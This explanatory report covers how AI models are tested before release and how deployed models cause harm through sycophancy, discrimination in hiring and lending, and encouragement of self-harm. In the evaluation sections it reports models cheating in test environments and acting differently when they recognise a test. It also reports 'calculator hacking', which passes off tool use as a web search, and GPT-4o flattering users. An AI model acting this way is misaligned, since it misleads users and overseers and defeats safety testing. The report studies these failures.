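Testing is harder still when users and models change each other. Companies collect users' reactions and train later versions on them, and users adapt their requests to what the model does well. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed how training on users' reactions can go wrong.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. A model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes intended to improve the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users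 and agree with them too readily. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so feedback from the buttons probably made the problem worse.

Before release, the update generally did well on the fixed question sets, including those on behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

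Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements, and it decided to release the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The exchange shows what the model could say to a vulnerable person, but it does not establish that anyone was injured, and OpenAI's account gives no number of people harmed.

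By Sunday, after monitoring feedback and other signals for two days, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

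In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, have volunteers try some models before release, and let behavioural problems block a release even if A/B results were good.

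The A/B test missed the problem even though it was a small trial with real people. It measured whether users liked the replies, and part of the problem was that the replies were too likeable. A trial with more users would have measured this more precisely but still missed the problem.

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. Many people could also see the fault in ordinary conversations. A fault that affected one user in 100,000, or appeared only after months of use, would probably still have been there after the weekend.

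### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test prompts often contain artificial details or an obvious temptation to misbehave, and models have become good at noticing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A developer who relied on what the model wrote would therefore miss most cases in which it recognised a test.

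Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. However, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

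Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

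But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six handled these less well in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

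A test score can therefore be too high or too low, so developers cannot assume that real behaviour will be worse. To find out, they have to compare the tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. None of these experiments concerned lending or conversations with suicidal users, so the size of the effect in those settings is uncertain. The effect could matter for discrimination, because a pair of loan files that differ only in the applicants' names looks very much like a test. Whether a model recognises a test matters much less for measurements of energy use.

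### Collingridge's dilemma

Similar problems arose with technology long before chatbots. David Collingridge described them in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and they are now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. Once they can see the effects, the technology is so established that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

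A developer can retrain an unreleased chatbot without inconveniencing anyone. A year after release, other firms may have built products on it, and some users may depend on it emotionally and could be distressed if the developer withdrew it. A bank that has reorganised its lending around a model may no longer employ enough people to assess applications by hand.

The second half of the dilemma applies more to some AI products than to others. OpenAI undid the GPT-4o update in days, but an electricity company that builds a power station for a data centre may expect to run it for decades, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A developer therefore needs to know more before release when a mistake would be harder to reverse.

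*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging as deeply with Collingridge's work. Collingridge did not see the dilemma as a reason to give up, and he proposed ways to keep technology controllable. Researchers can also address the first half of the dilemma by learning more about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change.

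### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to learn more from a small test. A standard test records whether a reply was dangerous. They instead estimated the probability that a given query would produce a dangerous reply, which can be well above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then ranked the queries by this probability and studied how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

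If Q(n) is the probability for the worst query in n, they found that it approximately follows the relationship

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants estimated from the ten worst queries in the test. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-10^6 chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10^5 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, a decrease of one-sixth. It should fall by a further sixth with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 for 10,000, 3.5 for 100,000 and 2.9 for a million. The worst query in a million would then succeed about once in 800 attempts. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

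To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

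The researchers also studied use without malicious intent. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts that assigned it various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two prepared answers may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended conversation.

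This is good evidence that developers can forecast some failures before seeing them. The accuracy is still modest for a release decision, because a tenfold error is the difference between 12 deaths a year and 120. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as the real ones. Their method therefore helps forecast rare failures, but offers little help when people start using a model in a new way.

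### Replaying real conversations

A newer method makes the test more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the identifying information and had an unreleased model write a new version of the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content and deception about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their predictions had been. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

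According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The method also largely avoided the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests.

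The simulation was most useful when a new model differed substantially from the old one. When the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which used prompts that had previously caused trouble, correctly predicted the direction in 7 of the 13. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

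It also greatly underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. Until they do, a developer cannot know in advance which of its predictions will be badly wrong.

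OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would occur 6,000 times in 1.2 billion messages. The company therefore continues to use red teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as one of several methods.

Outside researchers can do something similar with public data. When OpenAI started from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it started from its own recent data.

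### Simulated users, pilots and impact assessments

Replaying a conversation tests only the next reply. To study longer exchanges, a developer can have a second model play the user, such as a lonely teenager who returns every evening, and let the two talk for hundreds of turns. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This suggests that testing single replies may be enough for the kinds of misbehaviour they studied, which a grader can recognise in one reply. The result is weak evidence about emotional dependence, which is a change in the user. A simulation can show that change only if the model playing the user portrays it accurately.

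Pilots can harm the real people who take part. Releasing a chatbot to 1 per cent of 1.2 billion users would expose 12 million people. If each had one conversation in a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 12 times. The developer would still need a way to notice those failures, and the GPT-4o trial shows that it can easily measure the wrong thing. A two-week pilot also cannot show what happens after six months, and volunteers may be more confident or better informed than other users.

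A lender can run a safer pilot in which the model scores applications but loan officers still decide without seeing the scores. If the model would approve 60 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another, a few hundred applicants from each would be enough to reveal the gap. The lender could correct it before the model had affected anyone. The pilot would not show how officers will behave once they can see the scores.

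An impact assessment is a study of whom a project will affect and how, done before the project goes ahead. It is most reliable when the causal chain is already well understood. For example, engineers can estimate how much pollution a planned power station will produce. An assessment of ChatGPT in 2024 could have identified the possibility that users would come to rely on it emotionally, but nobody could have calculated from first principles how many would.

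### Which harms can developers test for early?

Each of the three main harms has parts that a developer can measure before release and parts that emerge only in use:

| Harm | Measurable before release | Measurable only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Gaps in a model's scores on a known lender's past applications | The effect of officers' decisions to follow or ignore the scores; gaps in uses that nobody expected |
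| Encouragement of self-harm | Replies to clear statements of suicidal intent; common failures in replayed conversations | Dependence that develops over months; the number of injuries |
| Environmental damage | Electricity used in training and per reply; expected emissions from a planned power supply | Total demand; the actual effects on people living nearby |

Much of the uncertainty about discrimination disappears once the developer knows which lender will use the model and can obtain the lender's records. Banning sales of the model for lending until then would therefore be a practical precaution. Developers can estimate energy use under low, medium and high demand, then replace the estimates with meter readings later.

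Self-harm is the hardest of the three to assess early. Better tests can improve estimates of how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies, but simulated users cannot be injured, so tests with them can't show how often those replies lead to injury. At the invented rates used earlier, one conversation in a billion leads to an injury. To rule out a rate that low, a pilot would need about 3 billion conversations without an injury, which is as many as all ChatGPT users would have in two and a half weeks at one conversation each per week.

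## Large-scale discrimination

Discrimination should be the easiest of the three harms to measure, because banks and employers record whom they accept and reject. However, the records often omit applicants' race, age or health, and the companies that hold them seldom publish them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few cases in which outsiders obtained the records of a real system, and from experiments in which researchers gave language models invented applications. Even in good records, a gap between groups does not prove that a model caused it, and a gap that a model did cause may still be lawful.

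### How a model comes to treat groups unequally

Developers often train a screening model on people who have already succeeded. The hiring company pymetrics, for example, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. It built each client's model by comparing how at least 50 of the client's current employees played with how random people from its database played (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). If most of those employees are white, and white and Black people tend to play one game slightly differently for reasons unrelated to the job, the model may treat the style more common among white people as a sign of talent.

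Deleting race from the data does not solve this, because other variables can act as proxies for it. A degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, suggests that an applicant is a Black man even if the form has no question about race or sex. A gap in someone's employment history may similarly indicate an illness.

Developers also have to choose what the model predicts, and a poor choice can produce a large gap between groups even when the data are accurate. The best-known example involves a conventional prediction model that predates today's chatbots. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software ignored race and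 predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent, which is unusually good evidence that the original target caused the bias. The researchers did not measure how many patients became sicker because they missed the extra care.

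The damage from a biased score also depends on what people do with it. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model, again not a language model, to help choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the officials who reviewed high-risk claims received no explanation of the score. Parents who had made small mistakes, or none, sometimes had to repay the entire benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

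The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But the model was only one cause of the affair. Officials also picked out families in other ways, and the ruinous repayments resulted from how the authorities interpreted the law. Nobody has established how many families would have avoided harm without the model. If a high score had led only to a phone call about a missing document, the same bias would have done far less harm.

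### Measuring a gap

An auditor usually starts with the selection-rate ratio, which US specialists also call the impact ratio. It is the share of one group that gets a favourable decision, divided by the same share for the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason for scrutiny. The gap must also be too large to attribute to chance.

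Suppose an employer interviews 9 per cent of older applicants and 12 per cent of younger ones. The ratio is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. To check for chance, the auditor calculates

z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, here 10.5 per cent, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the employer had no tendency to favour either group, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

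| Applicants per group | Older people interviewed | Younger people interviewed | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 | 24 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 0.75 | 9.8 |

With 200 applicants in each group, a gap of six interviews could easily be luck, but the same difference in rates with 20,000 in each group could not. The auditor must also compare the acceptance rates of 9 and 12 per cent, because the rejection rates of 91 and 88 per cent look almost equal.

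A ratio near 1 can still hide serious harm to people who belong to two groups at once. In this invented example, each of the four groups has the same number of applicants:

| Share interviewed | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| White applicants | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| All applicants | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A hiring process can interview Black and white applicants at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, yet interview Black women half as often as Black men or white women. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar but less clear-cut result from an experiment by An and colleagues, in which a language model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An auditor who looked only at race would have combined the two effects.

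Combining results from different jobs can also hide racial disparities. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' recommendations on nearly 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, correcting for the number of tests. At 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, the results for Black applicants failed the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of applications from Black people went to those positions.

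If the models for positions with such gaps had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed. These results come from real decisions, so they are more informative than laboratory tests, and the gaps arose even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. But only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, so the researchers probably missed some gaps. They also did not test whether the games predicted performance at work, and an employer might justify a gap by showing that they did. Guidance for New York City's bias-audit law does not address the difference between overall ratios and ratios for each position.

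Complete data may not settle the matter either, as with the invented bank whose two auditors used different fairness metrics. Suppose that the bank, which approved 90 per cent of the people in each group who would have repaid, also approved 15 per cent of those who would not have. For every 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 360 |
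| Would repay and approved | 540 | 324 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 640 |
| Would not repay but approved | 60 | 96 |
| Total approved | 600 | 420 |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 77% |

The bank makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups, but approval rates and repayment rates among approved applicants differ between the groups. It could equalize the approval rates by lending to another 180 people from the second group. Only 36 of the people it refused in that group would have repaid, so at least 144 of the new loans would fail.

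Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this conflict is general. If base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable favourable decisions. Which measure is fairest depends partly on why the base rates differ. If past discrimination left the second group poorer and less able to repay, a bank with equal error rates will carry that disadvantage into its lending decisions. However, approving loans that fail could also hurt the borrowers.

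### When many companies rely on one model

A worker rejected by one biased employer can apply to another, but this is unlikely to help if both use the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) compared companies that share one algorithm for ranking candidates with companies that use their own, less accurate rankings. Sharing the more accurate algorithm can still leave companies with weaker staff, because no company has a second opinion that might identify a good candidate the others missed.

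When employers use the same model, many more applicants can be rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose ten employers each interview half of the same 10,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is (1/2)^10, so about 10 people are rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, 5,000 people are rejected by all ten. Each employer still interviews half of its applicants, so an auditor who examined one employer at a time would notice no difference.

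Outcome homogenization is the concentration of bad outcomes on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper on hiring, proposed that it increases whenever systems share components, even if the systems are not identical. The hypothesis matters for language models because many products use the same few models.

Bommasani and colleagues found such clustering in the pymetrics data. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. Some employers used exactly the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. A more common cause of the clustering was probably that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and gave them to different models that weighed them similarly.

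The researchers compared the pymetrics data with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would agree about some of them. The pymetrics data are therefore strong evidence of clustering, but weaker evidence of how much of it came from shared software.

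The researchers also had pymetrics assess 939 people with 495 of its models. Each person would have received at least 52 recommendations, but people apply for a limited range of jobs. In a simulation based on more realistic choices, they had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Philosophers and economists disagree about how bad this is. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Hellman consider systematic exclusion at scale unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

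The same paper focuses on who gets a job, and it raises a problem for critics of monoculture. If the number of jobs stays the same, switching to a variety of algorithms may exclude different people rather than fewer. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which monoculture can raise applicants' average welfare while making companies worse off. But average welfare can rise while some applicants get nothing, and it matters who they are. If the shared model disadvantages a racial group, members of that group cannot avoid the bias by applying elsewhere.

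### What happens when language models read résumés

The experiment by Kline and colleagues measured discrimination by employers and found that distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which companies contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models. These experiments are much cheaper because a model can read thousands of résumés in a day. Some early results resembled human discrimination. Keita and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and in which three models that match résumés to jobs favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 per cent of cases.

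More recent experiments often find the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the US. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs to test for racial discrimination, and 13 of them judged twice as many to test for gender discrimination.

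GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names, and favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male applicants. Nine of them significantly favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant race or gender gap.

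Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, and others from that year may have behaved differently. The task was simpler than real screening, since the models were given only basic facts about each job and had to answer in one word.

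The reversal does appear in a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues summarise. Models in that study favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer and the job.

However, models have favoured men when estimating salaries. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated salaries from these résumés in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. This is compatible with the results on interviews, because a recruiter could prefer to interview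 women and still offer them less.

The salary gap also partly reflected how the candidates were described. The researchers had used words such as "technical" for male candidates and "understanding" for female candidates, to imitate how people often write about them. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

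Other details of the test can change the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical résumés without them. A Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores when the name suggested any of three racial groups, while a Claude model gave two well-qualified candidates higher scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six open-weight models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language. That experiment stated each candidate's demographic group, which real applications often do not, and this label was the main cause of the bias.

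Experiments like these are good evidence that a name can change a model's answer, because the researchers change only the name. They do not measure how often employers act on such answers. The results also differ so much between models and tasks that a company could not safely assume an updated model would be as biased or as fair as the one it replaced.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's products. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in the first US lawsuit to challenge AI screening software on a broad scale. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that employers rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. He and other plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools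 disadvantage Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. No court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

Mobley's own rejections cannot establish discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of success each time would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 rejections in a row. Among millions of applicants, many will be rejected that often without any bias, so the plaintiffs need to compare groups to show discrimination.

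Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims about the unequal effects of its tools to continue. In May 2025, she let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that they will have to prove a significant disparity, identify the specific practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. For preliminary certification, the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations that the same policy had affected them all.

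In the ruling of 22 June 2026, Lin held that Workday could face claims under California's anti-discrimination law even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly operated its job screening tools from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment.

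Workday won on other points. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. She also struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right. But Law360 reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

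The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the data from its bias tests secret, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. The judge also decided that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

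In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The company also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

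Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people who join a lawsuit about rejections are likely to report rejections from almost every employer. It would be far more informative to compare outcomes, by age and qualifications, for everyone who applied to each group of employers. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

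The complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, but Workday told the court that the component involved only connects employers to other companies' AI. The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics therefore cannot show how Workday's own tools treat applicants.

### Does discrimination have to be intended?

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer deliberately treats people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A difference in outcomes between groups does not alone decide a disparate impact case, because the employer can argue that the practice is job-related and necessary for the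 business, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. According to the order, the doctrine practically forces employers to consider race to avoid being sued over unequal results. For example, if the invented bank equalised approval rates by lending to riskier applicants from only one group, it would treat two people with the same chance of repaying differently because of their race.

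Defenders of the doctrine can point to the hospital software, which did not use race. Sicker Black patients could miss out on care without anyone intending it. A rule against deliberate discrimination would have done little for them, although the manufacturer could reduce the bias by choosing a better target for the software to predict. A model has no motives for a court to examine, so if the rule required intent, the applicant would have to prove what someone at the company was thinking.

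The order has already affected who brings such cases, but it cannot repeal a law that Congress passed. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and *Mobley* is continuing as a private suit. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo went further than the order by arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII itself.

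Opponents and defenders of disparate-impact law have more in common when a model changes its answer because of a name. Opponents should object to a screener that favours Black applicants over otherwise identical white ones, and defenders should object to one that favours the white applicants. Gao and colleagues consider neither bias acceptable.

Under EU equality directives, discrimination can be unlawful without intent. A neutral rule or practice counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin, age or other protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directives set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so a court has to judge whether the disadvantage is large enough, as well as whether it is justified. The EU AI Act adds duties for companies that provide or use AI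 recruitment systems, which it classes as high-risk. However, many European employers do not record applicants' ethnicity, so people may be unable to measure a gap between ethnic groups even when they have the right to challenge it.

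## Encouragement of self-harm

A single conversation log may show exactly what a chatbot wrote to a person who later died, whereas discrimination is visible only across many decisions. Nobody can tell from the log whether that person would have lived without the chatbot, which is why much of the debate about chatbots and self-harm concerns causation.

### How conversations become dangerous

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is most dangerous when the user is in despair. If a user says that nobody would miss him, a model that has learned to please users, as GPT-4o did in its April 2025 update, may reply that his view makes sense, whereas a friend would probably disagree.

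Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. Developers train models to respond to suicidal statements with support and the details of a crisis service, but after hundreds of messages the conversation may influence a reply more than this training does. OpenAI acknowledged such breakdowns in *Helping people when they need it most* and said it was trying to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It also uses a classifier, a separate program that looks for content to block, but this had let some harmful content through, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was.

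Emotional reliance on a chatbot makes a harmful reply more dangerous. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may come to trust it more than people who have less time to listen. Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, encourage this reliance by giving the chatbot a personality and presenting it as a friend or partner. Users may then see less of relatives who might notice that something is wrong. A chatbot can deepen that isolation by claiming to understand the user better than anyone else, or by helping a teenager keep a secret from a parent.

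It is hard to tell how much of this reliance chatbots cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported being lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants largely chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

### Failing to help, informing and encouraging

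A chatbot fails to help when it misses a sign of danger or responds inadequately, for example by praising a man's generosity when he writes that he is giving away everything he owns. It gives dangerous information when its answer would help the user carry out a plan. It actively encourages self-harm when it praises the idea, strengthens the user's resolve or argues against getting help.

One conversation can include all of these, but they need different remedies. A developer could prevent most dangerous answers by making the model refuse to discuss suicide at all, but the model would fail people who need to talk about how they feel. *EMPATH* (2026), which introduces a test for emotional-support chatbots, points out that a chatbot can pass standard safety tests and still keep repeating one emergency number to a user who asks for any other option.

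These failures also differ in marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what exists without it. Warning signs written in a notebook would also go unnoticed, and people can find some dangerous information with a search engine, although a chatbot can tailor it and answer follow-up questions. There are fewer equivalents to a chatbot that seems caring and argues for suicide in the middle of the night. Active encouragement is therefore the strongest candidate for an intolerable failure, even if missed warnings are more common.

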